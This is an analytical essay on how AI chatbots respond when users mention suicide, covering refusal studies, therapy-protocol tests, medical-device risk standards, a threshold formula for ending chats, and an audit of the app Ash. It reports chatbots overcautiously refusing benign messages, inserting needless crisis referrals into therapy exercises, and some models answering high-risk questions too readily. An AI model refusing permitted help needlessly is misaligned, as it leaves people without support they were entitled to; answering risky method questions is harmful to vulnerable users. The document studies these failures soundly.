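Tang and colleagues have done the fullest study of these experiences so far. In August 2025 they surveyed 53 people in the United States, of whom 32 used chatbots for mental health support and 21 were mental health professionals. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. They defined refusal broadly, as any reply that fails to engage with a request in the way the user could expect in that context. This included changing the subject as well as openly saying "I can't help with that".

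Survey participants read accounts of refusals and rated their psychological effect on a seven-point scale, from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Professionals gave an average rating of 4.07 and users 3.64. Across both groups, the average was 3.49 for the short-term effect (the first minutes or hours) and 4.07 for the long-term effect (days or longer).

Four is the midpoint of the scale, so the professionals thought the refusals did about as much good as harm, and the users thought them slightly harmful. The gap between the groups is small, and with so few people and such widely spread ratings (standard deviations of 1.70 and 1.92), chance could easily have produced it. The long-term figures are also predictions about other people's experiences, since nobody followed the users in the scenarios.

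The scenarios came from news reports and Reddit posts, and the researchers acknowledge that most were complaints, because people seldom post about a refusal that went well. This bias should have lowered the ratings, so an average near the midpoint is mildly encouraging for refusals in general and doesn't support the idea that they are usually damaging.

The interviews are more informative than the ratings. Tang and colleagues use the interviews to divide a refusal into five phases, the first of which begins before the chatbot refuses.

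Users form expectations of chatbots. One interviewee, who was disabled, saved her limited energy for the people in her life and talked to ChatGPT the rest of the time. She said that without it she would simply be lonelier. Another user was furious when a chatbot he regarded as a friend would not discuss something with him. Both users and clinicians wanted chatbots to explain their limits before a conversation becomes intimate. One clinician compared this to telling new patients that the law requires her to act if she believes they may kill themselves.

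The second phase is the trigger, when the software flags a message as risky. Users complained most about being misread. One man remarked that alcohol tired him more as he got older, and the chatbot told him it could not give medical advice. He wished it had checked what he meant. The professionals also preferred a question to an immediate refusal, and one suggested grading the risk as clinicians do.

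Open refusals made some users feel ashamed, as if they had done something wrong. Disguised refusals, which steer the conversation elsewhere in a friendly tone, seemed gentler at first. But the disabled interviewee came to prefer open refusals, because she could recognise them and knew that something she had written had set off the system. With disguised refusals, she could no longer tell which replies to trust. She liked Replika's wording, which attributed the limit to the chatbot: "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic."

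In the fourth phase, the chatbot refers the user elsewhere. Users' reactions depended largely on what help they could reach. The man who had been furious later decided that "ChatGPT did the right thing by telling me to seek assistance". He lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. The disabled woman avoided the 988 crisis line because she feared it would trace her location or send the police. The man who had mentioned alcohol felt patronised when the chatbot told him to see a doctor.

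The professionals mostly defended referrals. One said a bare crisis number could make people feel that "the AI is hanging up on them", and suggested asking which of two services the person would be more likely to use. Another concluded that directing users to a human was still the best default, since nobody can predict how they will take a chatbot's words. So these clinicians wanted more questions and kinder wording, but they did not want a chatbot to manage a crisis on its own.

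The last phase is what the user does after the refusal. Some users accepted it, and one switched from ChatGPT to Gemini. Another understood that the refusal was meant to keep them safe but still felt that nobody could help. Professionals suggested that the chatbot check later whether the user had contacted anyone.

Much of the study's evidence concerned ordinary conversations about ageing, religion or a quarrel, and few of the reported refusals followed a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. The study shows many ways a refusal can go wrong, but it cannot be used to estimate how often refusals harm people at risk of suicide.

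### A gentler way to refuse

Ni and Yang propose a replacement for the sudden refusal, which they call the Compassionate Completion Standard. It accepts that a chatbot must sometimes decline to go further, and it spreads the refusal over ten steps:

1. Before any crisis, the chatbot explains that it is an AI with safety rules and promises to say when it reaches one.
2. When it detects risk, it flags the message internally and slows the conversation down without stopping it.
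3. It acknowledges the user's distress.
4. It explains in plain language that a safety rule may limit the topic, and asks how the user feels about that.
5. It offers two to four safe options, such as a calming exercise, a message to a trusted person or a planned call to a helpline, and lets the user choose.
6. It matches the intensity of the user's feelings in a steady, caring tone and avoids sounding scripted.
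7. It takes responsibility for the limit and makes clear that the user has done nothing wrong.
8. It works out the next step with the user, for instance what to say when they call.
9. It checks that the user understands the plan and agrees with it.
10. It sums up what the user has achieved and explains how they can resume the conversation.

Ni and Yang adapted these steps from counselling ethics and from the methods therapists use to repair a damaged relationship with a client. They describe the whole standard as a design hypothesis. Nobody had tested it as of their 2025 article, and they ask for randomised trials.

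Some of the steps look worthwhile even without a trial. Explaining the limits in advance, naming the rule and taking responsibility for it require little effort, and they are close to what the users interviewed by Tang and colleagues asked for. Offering a choice is similar to the clinician's suggestion about crisis services.

Other steps could cause trouble. A user who says they are about to act needs the eighth step first, but the sequence has no way to skip to it. Ni and Yang themselves want trials to check whether the procedure prolongs dangerous conversations. Matching users' emotions and inviting them back would also strengthen the attachment that, in Ni and Yang's theory, makes a refusal hurt. Common Sense Media, which doesn't want chatbots to ask inviting follow-up questions, would probably see the tenth step as another attempt to keep a teenager engaged.

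### Crisis messages in the middle of therapy

Safety replies can also interrupt treatment. Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, tested four models on material from prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. The patient recounts a traumatic memory in detail and stays with the distress long enough to learn that it is bearable. A therapist following the protocol says little while the patient does this and occasionally asks how strong the distress is.

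The researchers took 250 moments from synthetic therapy conversations and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.5 122B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-OSS-20B to reply as the therapist. Three other AI models scored the replies on six points, including whether they acknowledged the patient's distress, suited the therapy and followed the protocol.

Nearly all the replies acknowledged the distress, but many were poor therapy. The most common fault was to pull the patient out of the memory, such as by telling someone reliving a car crash to notice their feet on the floor and breathe. That is kind advice in most settings, but in exposure therapy it reinforces the avoidance the treatment is meant to overcome. In 49 cases, Gemini treated the memory as a present emergency. It told a patient recalling a hostage-taking to follow the instructions of the authorities at the scene.

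The third fault was inserting crisis lines or emergency services into an exercise that did not call for them. The judges flagged this 274 times: 139 for Gemini, 83 for Qwen, 50 for GPT-OSS and two for Sonnet. The large difference between models suggests that developers can train a model to recognise a painful memory without training it to ignore danger.

Scores were lowest at imminent risk, the most dangerous level. Therapeutic appropriateness fell to between 0.22 and 0.33 out of 1 for three of the models, and the replies from Qwen and Gemini did not follow the protocol at all. But only six of the 250 moments were at this level, and the paper gives Sonnet's appropriateness score there as 0.72 in one place and 0.33 in another. Following an exposure protocol may also be the wrong aim when a patient is in imminent danger.

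A second experiment used 146 exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a therapist helps a client question an unhelpful thought and find a more balanced one. All four models did well. The researchers then added statements such as "I've been having thoughts of hurting myself" to 29 of the exercises. GPT-OSS completed only 71% of the task, down from 92%, and sometimes stopped mid-sentence. Sonnet finished the exercises but often added a safety check at the end, and its score for avoiding unnecessary safety content fell from 0.99 to 0.61. Qwen and Gemini changed little, and the researchers call them robust.

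That verdict is hard to accept. When someone mentions thoughts of hurting themselves, a therapist has good reason to ask about them, and Sonnet came closer to asking than the two models the paper praises. The models were instructed to leave out crisis resources unless danger was imminent, but a therapist would need to ask to know whether it was.

Suhas and colleagues also blame safety training for the failures without comparing any model before and after such training. Qwen and Gemini did badly in the first experiment and well in the second, so the two experiments do not show the same pattern, contrary to their claim. No human clinician checked the scores, and the AI judges' scores often differed. On whether a reply suited the therapy, one judge's scores averaged 0.52 and another's 0.90.

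The first experiment does show that software can raise a false alarm by treating a painful memory as an emergency. This matters most for applications built to provide structured treatment. Someone who describes an assault to a general-purpose chatbot late at night is probably not doing a therapy exercise, and may need the reassurance that the judges marked down.

### One message, three replies

Suppose a woman writes to a general-purpose chatbot at one in the morning. She says she has slept badly since her divorce, and some nights she wishes she could fall asleep and not wake up. This is passive ideation, the lowest of the five levels on the Columbia scale. She may have had other thoughts that she has not mentioned.

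If the chatbot ends the conversation, it tells her it cannot continue, shows a crisis number and locks the chat. She may call. If she does not, she is alone again and has learned to leave that sentence out next time. If she was already planning to act that night, the chatbot has given her a number without finding out how urgently she needed help.

A scripted referral keeps the chat open. The chatbot says it is sorry she feels this way and urges her to contact a crisis line or a professional. Being able to go on writing is an improvement, but a system that only has a script will answer her next message about the divorce with the same advice, still without asking how much danger she is in.

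The third reply acknowledges how worn out she is, gives her the crisis number and asks whether she is having thoughts of killing herself. The question should be direct. *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* cites earlier work showing that doctors' phrasing biases patients' answers. A question like "You're not thinking of suicide, are you?" encourages the person to say no.

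If she says no, the chatbot can talk about the divorce and the sleepless nights, help her think of somebody she could tell, and ask again later, since risk can change within one conversation. If she says yes, it asks whether she has a plan, intends to act and has the means. If she intends to act that night, the chatbot should focus on getting a person to her. It urges her to call emergency services or the crisis line now and to ask someone nearby to come over, and it alerts a human if the product has a way to do so. It keeps the chat open until somebody has taken over.

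Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people send this message and 20 of them are close to acting. The question identifies 16 of the 20 and wrongly raises concern about 98 of the other 980. The chatbot now has 114 people to treat as urgent, and about one in seven of them is in real danger, compared with one in 50 before it asked. Of the remaining 886, fewer than one in 200 are in real danger. Responding strongly to 114 people is easier to justify than locking the chat for all 1,000.

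Four people answered no when the truth was yes, so the question missed them. They still have the crisis number, because the chatbot gave it to everyone, and the chatbot can ask them again. The danger is that it will treat a false no as evidence that the user is safe. Anthropic's late-2025 models did worse in long test conversations than on single messages, so a chatbot that stays may also fail to notice when the answer changes. The case for the third reply is therefore stronger the better a model can follow a long conversation.

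### Warmth is not treatment

Critics object that a sympathetic chatbot can make someone feel better without treating anything, and that the comfort may keep them from people who could help. Results from Suhas and colleagues support the first claim. At imminent risk, three of the four models scored between 0.89 and 1.00 for acknowledging the patient's distress, but two of those three scored only 0.33 for suitable therapy. A user who judges a chatbot by how understood they feel would not notice the weaker therapy.

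One user whom Siddals and colleagues interviewed had turned to chatbots more than 50 times and found that they did not help when his emotions were most intense. The Czech woman who wanted warmth from her chatbot also said that it failed her when everything was bad. Trials of therapy chatbots have reported improvements in symptoms, but there is not the same evidence for general-purpose chatbots that sound kind.

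The case for staying requires the conversation to establish how much danger the person is in and bring them closer to someone who can help. Neither task requires treating depression, which crisis line volunteers don't do either. If a chatbot offers only sympathy, night after night, it does neither task, and the objection that warmth is not a treatment succeeds against it.

Whether chatbots keep people from care is harder to settle, because the interviews give mixed evidence. Many of the people Siddals and colleagues interviewed had turned to a chatbot because therapy was too expensive, unavailable or had not helped, so they had little care for a chatbot to replace. One man said talking to a chatbot had made him comfortable enough to start seeing a human therapist. But people whom a chatbot has drawn away from others are unlikely to volunteer for a study of how chatbots help. The Hemingway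 Report gives a hypothetical example, Marcus, who finds his AI companion easier than his busy friends and does not think of himself as lonely.

If users withdraw from other people as they come to rely on a chatbot, they do so over months, and ending a chat when a user mentions suicide comes too late to prevent it. By then the user already relies on the chatbot, and ending the chat takes that support away. Reminders of the chatbot's limits and questions about friends, family and therapists would have to start much earlier, in conversations that contain no sign of danger.

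A chatbot that stays in the conversation can also do more than recommend care. One American woman told Siddals and colleagues that when things got too dark, Pi encouraged her to talk to her therapist, who knew she used Pi. If a user's therapist does not know about the user's suicidal thoughts, a chatbot could help the user find the words to disclose them. ChatGPT failed to do this for Sophie Rottenberg.

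## The case for accepting some risk

Some users will die by suicide however a company sets its thresholds. Insel thinks this should surprise nobody, given how many people turn to chatbots for support and that people in outpatient therapy die by suicide too. Some clinicians and developers therefore ask whether a chatbot is safe enough, as a regulator would ask about a pacemaker, because they think it makes no sense to demand one that never fails. The answer depends on the product's benefits as well as its harms.

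### What "safe" means for a medical device

Makers of medical devices follow ISO 14971, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization. It defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk", according to Medical Device HQ's *The illustrated guide to risk management for medical devices and ISO 14971*, so a device can carry some risk and still count as safe.

ISO 14971 (ISO, 2019) defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates the risks, reduces them and monitors whether the measures work. Some risk, called residual risk, always remains. The manufacturer must set objective criteria for how much of it is acceptable, but the standard gives no figure. According to a vendor's guide, Mitigon's *ISO 14971:2019*, a manufacturer that cannot practicably reduce the residual risk enough to meet those criteria must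 assess whether the medical benefits outweigh it.

A manufacturer therefore cannot use a product's benefits to justify leaving out a cheap safeguard. The standard also has a clause on risks created by protective measures. A company that applied it to a chatbot would have to count both the harm an abrupt refusal might do and the harm it might prevent.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before they go on sale, recognises the standard and reasons in a similar way. According to its *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019), reviewers weigh probable benefits against probable risks and accept that they will never be completely certain of either. In one hypothetical example, the FDA would probably approve an implant for a severe chronic condition even though the surgery carries a 1% chance of death,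 because about 75% of patients benefit substantially and nothing else has worked for them. In a real case, the agency turned down a heart monitor that saved patients about three days in hospital, because implanting it took two days in hospital and risked complications, and similar devices did the same job without surgery.

By November 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none for mental health, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025).

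### Safe for which job?

Daniel Barron, a psychiatrist, argues in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* that an AI system is safe or unsafe only for a particular task. A patient misses a session if scheduling software confuses two time zones, but may come to serious harm if software that checks medication makes a mistake. Barron thinks regulating AI as one category makes as little sense as regulating "drugs" as one.

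When a user mentions suicide, a chatbot may have several jobs, such as offering support, recognising imminent danger and connecting the user with a person. It could do one well and another badly. Barron's approach suits purpose-built applications, whose makers have chosen the job. Users of a general-purpose chatbot choose the job themselves, and within a few messages they may go from asking for help with a cover letter to saying they want to die.

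The medical-device standard ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning uses they did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour. ISO notes that makers of other products can follow the standard's process too. Insel cites an estimate that about 20% of ChatGPT's weekly users seek psychological support, so its maker can foresee that use.

### People as the benchmark

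Nicholas Jacobson, whose team at Dartmouth developed Therabot, warned an FDA advisory committee in November 2025 against expecting perfection. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), he compared mental-health chatbots to autonomous vehicles, which are judged against human performance. He still asks for randomised trials, and in Therabot's trial his team monitored every message in near real time and stepped in when necessary.

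Clinicians are not very good at predicting suicide. *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* cites meta-analyses in which nearly half of the patients who later died by suicide had been rated low risk. Insel says that most people who die by suicide deny suicidal intent when a clinician asks.

The clinicians were trying to predict a future death, which is much harder than noticing that a user has just written of plans to die tonight. Almost any clinician would notice such a message, so the clinicians' record at prediction doesn't justify a chatbot missing half of the people in danger. If safety depends on the task, as Barron argues, each task also needs its own human benchmark.

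The comparison with cars also fails because researchers can compare crashes per mile for human and automated drivers, but nobody has a similar count of deaths and rescues per million conversations. Insel says the real question is whether chatbots make things better or worse, and nobody can tell that from a list of deaths among users. He also thinks a chatbot may be less a treatment than a "front door" to the mental health system, so making things better would include bringing people to care they would not otherwise have reached.

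Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) take the argument for accepting risk furthest in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*. They think some companies answer users in crisis with refusals and stock referrals mainly to avoid liability, and they call this design "unacceptable". They write that AI crisis support will always sometimes fail unexpectedly, but that it could do "outsized good". They suggest that governments protect developers from liability if their products follow agreed guidelines. Microsoft, which makes the chatbot Copilot, could benefit from such protection, and half of the 14 authors worked there during at least part of the writing.

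### What Woebot's oversight cost

Alison Darcy, the psychologist who founded Woebot Health, has run the kind of safety system regulators might ask for, and she warns that it has drawbacks. Her company launched the chatbot Woebot in 2017. It repeatedly told users that it was a robot and not a crisis service, and that no human was reading their messages in real time. When its software detected worrying language, it repeated these reminders and offered to direct the user to emergency services.

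The chatbot had a safety committee made up of the chief clinical officer, a vice-president who was a physician, and a paid outside physician, who chaired it. A head of device vigilance with a doctorate investigated possible harms, supported by a biostatistician, research assistants and project managers. Staff collected user reports, sent follow-up surveys and reviewed transcripts in which the software had detected worrying language. Serious events required an expedited report within 24 hours. Darcy says these measures, for a device that did not pose a significant risk, went far beyond what ethics boards require of much academic research.

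More than 1.5 million people used Woebot, and the company detected no serious adverse events, but this may reflect what the company could detect as much as what happened to its users. If one user in 10,000 had attempted suicide while using the app, there would have been 150 attempts. Surveys or transcripts might have revealed some of them, but the company would have had no record of an attempt by a user who stopped writing and never answered a survey.

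Darcy supports oversight but wants regulators to "right size" it. She argues that when doing the right thing is very slow and expensive, companies may be tempted to operate as if the rules did not apply to them. Jacobson warns in *An Academic Perspective on Developing & Regulating Generative AI for Mental Health* that if regulators concentrate on developers who openly apply for approval, general-purpose chatbots will dominate by default, without the same safeguards. Both built products that strict rules would burden, but they are probably right about the incentive. Their argument is weaker for the largest AI companies, which could easily pay for a committee like Woebot's.

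### A threshold for interrupting

None of this settles when a chatbot should interrupt a particular conversation. Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains a method Pauker and Kassirer devised for making that choice.

The inequality in the case for stopping early has the same form. As before, p is the probability of danger (here, imminent danger) and C is the net cost of a needless interruption. B, the net benefit of interrupting someone who is in danger, takes the place of D. Interrupting is worthwhile when

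pB > (1 − p)C

or, as long as B + C is positive, when

p > C / (B + C).

Only the ratio of B to C affects the threshold, so the units do not matter. Suppose interrupting a person in danger does 99 times as much good as a needless interruption does harm, so B is 99 and C is 1. The threshold is 1/100, or 1%.

This assumes that the interruption delivers its full benefit. If it consists of a phone number and few people call, it delivers perhaps only a tenth of that benefit. B then falls to 9.9 and the threshold rises to 1/10.9, or about 9%.

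An interruption may also harm some of the people in danger. If that harm comes to 12 on the same scale, B is 9.9 − 12, or −2.1. The final formula is no longer valid, because it involves dividing by B + C, which is now negative. The first inequality still applies, but its left side is at most zero and its right side is at least zero, so no value of p makes interrupting worthwhile. Under these assumptions the chatbot should never end the conversation, even if certain that the user is in danger.

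### Why a referral needs less certainty than termination

Doctors already use very different thresholds of certainty for different treatments. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives malaria and chemotherapy as examples. Malaria can kill quickly, so a doctor may treat it even when it is not very probable. Chemotherapy is so toxic that doctors want to be nearly certain the patient has cancer before giving it.

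*Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* describes an economic study of software that flags patients in American primary care. Offering the flagged patients a safety plan and phone calls was cost-effective if at least 0.8% of them were true positives for a suicide attempt. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which takes more resources, the figure was 1.7%. A chatbot company can't simply adopt these numbers, because they reflect health care costs, whereas a needless interruption mainly harms the user.

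The table applies the formula to a chatbot, using invented values for B and C on the same scale as before.

| Choice | B | C | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the conversation with a crisis referral, compared with an ordinary reply | 9.9 | 1 | 9.2% |
| Add a crisis referral and continue, compared with an ordinary reply | 8 | 0.02 | 0.25% |
| End the conversation, compared with adding a referral and continuing | 1.9 | 0.98 | 34% |

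Adding a referral achieves most of the benefit of refusing or ending the conversation, since the user sees the same phone number, and a user who doesn't need it can ignore it. A referral is therefore worth adding at a much lower probability of danger.

A company deciding whether to lock a chat should use the last row, because it could instead add a referral and keep talking. Compared with that option, ending the conversation is worthwhile on these numbers only when the user is at least 34% likely to be in imminent danger. Compared with an ordinary reply, the threshold is 9%. If ending the chat adds no benefit over giving a referral and continuing, it isn't worthwhile at any probability.

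A direct question can change the probability p before the chatbot has to choose. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a 1980 version of the model with two thresholds. If a disease is very unlikely, the doctor neither tests nor treats. If it is likely enough, the doctor treats without testing. Between the two thresholds, the doctor investigates further. The easiest way for a chatbot to investigate is to ask about suicide.

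In the earlier invented example of 1,000 people who write at night of wishing not to wake up, 2% were close to acting. That is well above the threshold for a referral but well below both thresholds for ending the chat. Among those whose answers raised concern when the chatbot asked, about 14% were close to acting. For this group, ending the chat would be better than an ordinary reply but worse than a referral and further conversation. Alerting a person could be better than either, because its benefit in a real emergency may be far larger.

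The calculation is only as accurate as the numbers used in it. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* points out that the costs and benefits of a treatment are often hard to quantify, and the harm of feeling rejected by a chatbot is harder to quantify than most. Safety tests can also contain an unstated judgement about B and C. The scoring guide for *VERA-MH* (2026), an evaluation of mental-health chatbots, rates a missed risk as having high potential for harm and a false alarm as having low potential. That is reasonable if the false alarm leads to a question or a banner, but much less reasonable if it locks the chat.

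People can also disagree about the values themselves. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term, C, for how heavily the patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. If a user minds a needlessly ended conversation three times as much as the company assumes, C rises from 1 to 3 and the threshold in the first row rises from 9% to 23%. A teenager telling somebody about their distress for the first time may well mind this more than an adult who has seen the same banner twenty times.

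### Better than what?

B and C both depend on what would happen otherwise, so people who choose different baselines can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts.

Chatbots look best when compared with no help at all. Jacobson says that three in five people with a mental health disorder do not receive even minimally adequate care. When no alternative exists, the FDA also considers what would happen to patients without treatment. But a bad product can be worse than nothing. Diana Zuckerman, a psychologist by training who runs the National Center for Health Research, made this point in *Testimony of Dr. Diana Zuckerman at the FDA Advisory Committee* (2025). Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected to filling "poorly-defined treatment 'gaps'" with substitutes for therapy, and asked why people with serious diagnoses refuse standard care.

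Researchers often compare mental-health apps with a waiting list. This is better than having no comparison group, because many people with depression improve without treatment. But people in the app group also get attention and the hope of improvement, so doing better than a waiting list does not show that the app's therapy works. At the FDA meeting, Torous worried that many studies had relied on waiting lists or inactive controls. Such trials also provide little evidence about what a chatbot should do in the ten minutes after a user mentions suicide.

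A crisis line is a harder standard for the chatbot to meet during those ten minutes, because it offers a trained person at any hour. If most users would call one when the chatbot stopped, stopping would look far better. How many actually call is a factual question, and Insel thinks there is little evidence that showing people the number is an effective intervention.

Many people compare these applications with a therapist, which is a fair standard for a product that offers to replace therapy. That standard is less useful for deciding whether to end a chat at one in the morning, when even a user who has a therapist probably can't reach them.

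A regulator deciding whether an application may go on sale should compare it with the care its users could realistically get. Before ending a conversation, a company should consider what the user is likely to do next. If she calls a crisis line or wakes a relative, the interruption has worked. But she may also go to bed without contacting anyone, or open another chatbot with weaker safeguards. Because she may switch to a less safe chatbot, Darcy and Jacobson's argument has some bearing on single conversations too.

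### The standards of other care

Arthur Kleinman, a psychiatrist and anthropologist, writes in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences publication that the ethical and legal requirements for AI treatments "should be no different from those that do not employ AI". He wants the FDA and professional bodies to evaluate these treatments for harms such as suicide, provoked psychosis and worsening depression, and human experts to oversee them so that AI does not judge AI by its own standards. He also doubts that the savings will go to patients, since earlier health technologies have tended to raise profits and put efficiency ahead of care.

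Kleinman's demand leaves some room for "safe enough". Drugs and devices reach patients with known risks because someone has weighed those risks against evidence of benefit. AI held to the same requirements would not have to be free of risk, but its makers would have to produce the evidence, obtain informed consent and keep looking for harm. Most companies whose chatbots people use for support have not done this. Kleinman's objection therefore holds against anyone who uses "safe enough" to mean that a product seems to help more people than it hurts.

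Hank Greely, a law professor who writes in the same publication, would allow risky new technologies outside research only after somebody has proved them safe and effective. He reasons that controls become slow and costly once many people and companies depend on a product. It is too late to take this approach with general-purpose chatbots. Withdrawing emotional support from everyone until the trials are complete would itself be an abrupt interruption on a very large scale.

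Zuckerman disputes a different assumption, that developers can tell users with mild problems from those with severe ones. The FDA regulates products for mental disorders more strictly than those for general wellness, but she says their users overlap. Someone who starts with poor coping skills may unpredictably develop suicidal thoughts, especially in adolescence. She also warns that the risk of suicide can rise when a patient with major depression begins to improve, so a user who sounds better is not necessarily safer.

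At the same meeting, Thomas Hull of Slingshot argued that wellness products like Ash can remain low risk under existing rules. His company's own data give Zuckerman some support. According to Insel, an AI model that reviewed 20,000 conversations with Ash flagged 800 of them as high risk for suicide or self-harm. Some of those flags were false alarms, but a company whose application has anything like that share of dangerous conversations can't leave them for others to handle.

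A wellness label should therefore not excuse an application from having a good crisis response, but this does not mean the application should end more conversations. The threshold formula does not require dividing users into mild and severe, because p can change with every message. However, it does require software that can estimate p reasonably well, and Zuckerman's doubts apply to that too.

### Risks that users did not choose

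ISO notes that people judge a risk partly by whether exposure seems involuntary and whether the people exposed are vulnerable. Both apply to a person in crisis. The patient in the FDA's implant example can learn the odds, discuss them with a surgeon and decline the implant, but a chatbot user usually learns the company's threshold when a banner appears or the chat closes.

The formula makes this worse in one respect, because it lets a gain for one person cancel a loss for another. A higher threshold may spare thousands of people a needless interruption but lead to the death of one person who would have called for help if interrupted. A surgeon also works with averages, but each patient who accepts the risk of the implant stands to gain from it, whereas the user who dies gains nothing from other people's smoother conversations.

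A lower threshold for ending conversations also imposes a risk that users did not choose, because some of the people it cuts off may be in danger. Since every setting puts somebody at risk, the company should at least disclose the setting, explain who is likely to bear its errors and give users some say in it.

Users' preferences are relevant evidence. Kaveladze and colleagues cite a survey of American adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis. Most wanted as much help as possible, including referrals, and were less concerned about potential harms. But the survey included only people who had chosen to confide in a chatbot and had survived. The FDA recognises in its guidance that some patients will accept a high risk for a small benefit while others are more cautious. This is an argument for letting people choose where the product can offer a choice.

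OpenAI's Trusted Contact lets users decide in advance whom the company may alert. An application could similarly ask new users how readily they would want it to involve another person, since an answer given on an ordinary day carries more weight than a box ticked during a crisis. Children can't reasonably be expected to make that decision alone, and Kaveladze and colleagues limit their proposal to adults and older adolescents.

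## Whether software can tell remote risk from imminent danger

A threshold for interrupting a conversation is useful only if the software can tell which users are above it. Software can often detect that someone is writing about suicide, but judging whether that person is about to act is much harder, and most published tests do not measure how well software does this.

### How Ash looks for risk

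*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest public account of such a system, Slingshot's purpose-built application Ash. Ash handles risk in two places. One is the conversational model, which Slingshot trained on de-identified psychotherapy data and experts' annotations. This model writes the replies, judges when a user needs a crisis referral, and gives them the number, either 988 or a local equivalent.

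A separate risk classifier reads the user's messages but not Ash's replies. A fast filter picks out any message that might concern suicide or self-injury, and a slower language model then checks it. If the check confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns, or until the session ends. The banner does not stop the conversation, so a user who mentions an old suicide attempt may see it alongside an ordinary reply from Ash.

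The researchers, four of whom work for Slingshot, also audited 20,000 real conversations with users who had agreed to share their data. A language model read each conversation four times and flagged those that might involve suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Psychologists then reviewed every flagged conversation that the live classifier had missed.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
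| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Readings needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Already detected by the live classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Reviewed by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as suicidal thoughts or self-injury | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, with no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

The judge flagged 800 conversations in all. A flag meant only that the subject might have come up, although Insel described the flagged conversations as high risk. In September, one positive reading out of four was enough to flag a conversation. The researchers raised that threshold in December because the clinicians could not keep up with the false alarms.

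In 77 of the 80 confirmed conversations that the classifier missed, the conversational model still gave crisis resources. The three exceptions all concerned self-injury. One user wrote an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of the session. Another agreed to contact a person, but Ash gave no hotline. The third wrote that an urge to self-injure had gone away after talking to Ash, but the audit counts that conversation as a failure.

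Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 3 in 800, or 0.38%. Those 800 conversations include 264 false alarms and 456 that the classifier had already detected. A more informative rate is 3 in 80, or nearly 4%, which is how often the conversational model failed to make up for the classifier missing a genuine case.

The audit does not report the live classifier's sensitivity, but its counts show that the classifier missed at least 15% of the genuine cases among the conversations the judge flagged. This minimum assumes that all 456 conversations the classifier detected were genuine, in which case it missed 80 of 536. The second part of the audit suggests that the true share may be much higher.

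### What six cases can show

An audit of only flagged conversations cannot find cases the judge missed. The researchers therefore drew 600 conversations at random from the 20,000 and gave them to clinicians, who did not know the judge's or the classifier's results. The clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six. Ash had given crisis resources in all six, and the judge had flagged them all, along with five of the other 594, a specificity of 99.2%.

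Six out of six is a sensitivity of 100%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%. A judge that recognises 90% of all cases has a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of recognising six in a row, and one that recognises 80% has a 26% chance. Even a judge that recognises 54% would get all six right about once in 40 tries, so six cases are too few to rule out a judge that misses nearly half.

The same interval applies to Ash's own replies, since it also succeeded six times out of six. The researchers instead express the uncertainty as an upper limit on failures of 0.5% of all conversations. Only about 1% of the conversations contained a case, so this low limit offers little reassurance.

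The judge's perfect score also does not measure how well the live classifier protects users. The judge reads a finished conversation several times, whereas the live classifier has to react while the user is still writing. If the 1% rate holds for all 20,000 conversations, about 200 of them contained a genuine case, and the live classifier missed at least 80, or 40%. However, six cases are too few to estimate the 1% rate precisely.

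The audit also did not separate remote risk from imminent danger. Its reviewers recorded whether suicidal thoughts or self-injury were present and whether the user received crisis resources. They would have counted someone with a suicide plan for that night the same as someone who occasionally wishes not to wake up.

### When an indirect answer is caution

Another part of the study comes closer to testing whether a model can grade risk. It uses 30 questions about suicide that McBain and colleagues had compiled and clinicians had rated from very low to very high risk. A very-low-risk question might be which American state has the highest suicide rate, while the riskiest are requests for information that could help someone die. Stamatis and colleagues put each question to each model 100 times and counted how often it gave the information requested. They classed a reply as indirect if it acknowledged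 the question but moved on to the user's feelings or to safety.

| Clinicians' rating of the question | Ash | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 5.25% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Low | 26.6% | 89% | 93% | 92.4% |
| Medium | 18.3% | 61.9% | 68.7% | 66.1% |
| High | 0% | 33.6% | 78.8% | 56.2% |
| Very high | 0.17% | 0% | 13.7% | 0.17% |

Ash was right to hold back on the highest-risk questions, which GPT-5.1 in particular answered too often. But a model that can distinguish levels of risk should answer less often as the risk rises. GPT-5's answer rate falls at every step, whereas Ash's is lower for the safest questions than for the medium-risk ones. On this test, GPT-5 was better than Ash at ranking questions by risk, though Ash was more cautious.

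The researchers acknowledge that Ash's low rate could reflect sensitivity to risk, a conservative policy or indiscriminate avoidance. They give "Can I ask what is bringing this up for you?" as an example of an indirect reply. That is a sensible question in a mental-health application, because someone who opens a therapy app to find out how many people die by suicide each year may well have a personal reason, and asking is the way to find out.

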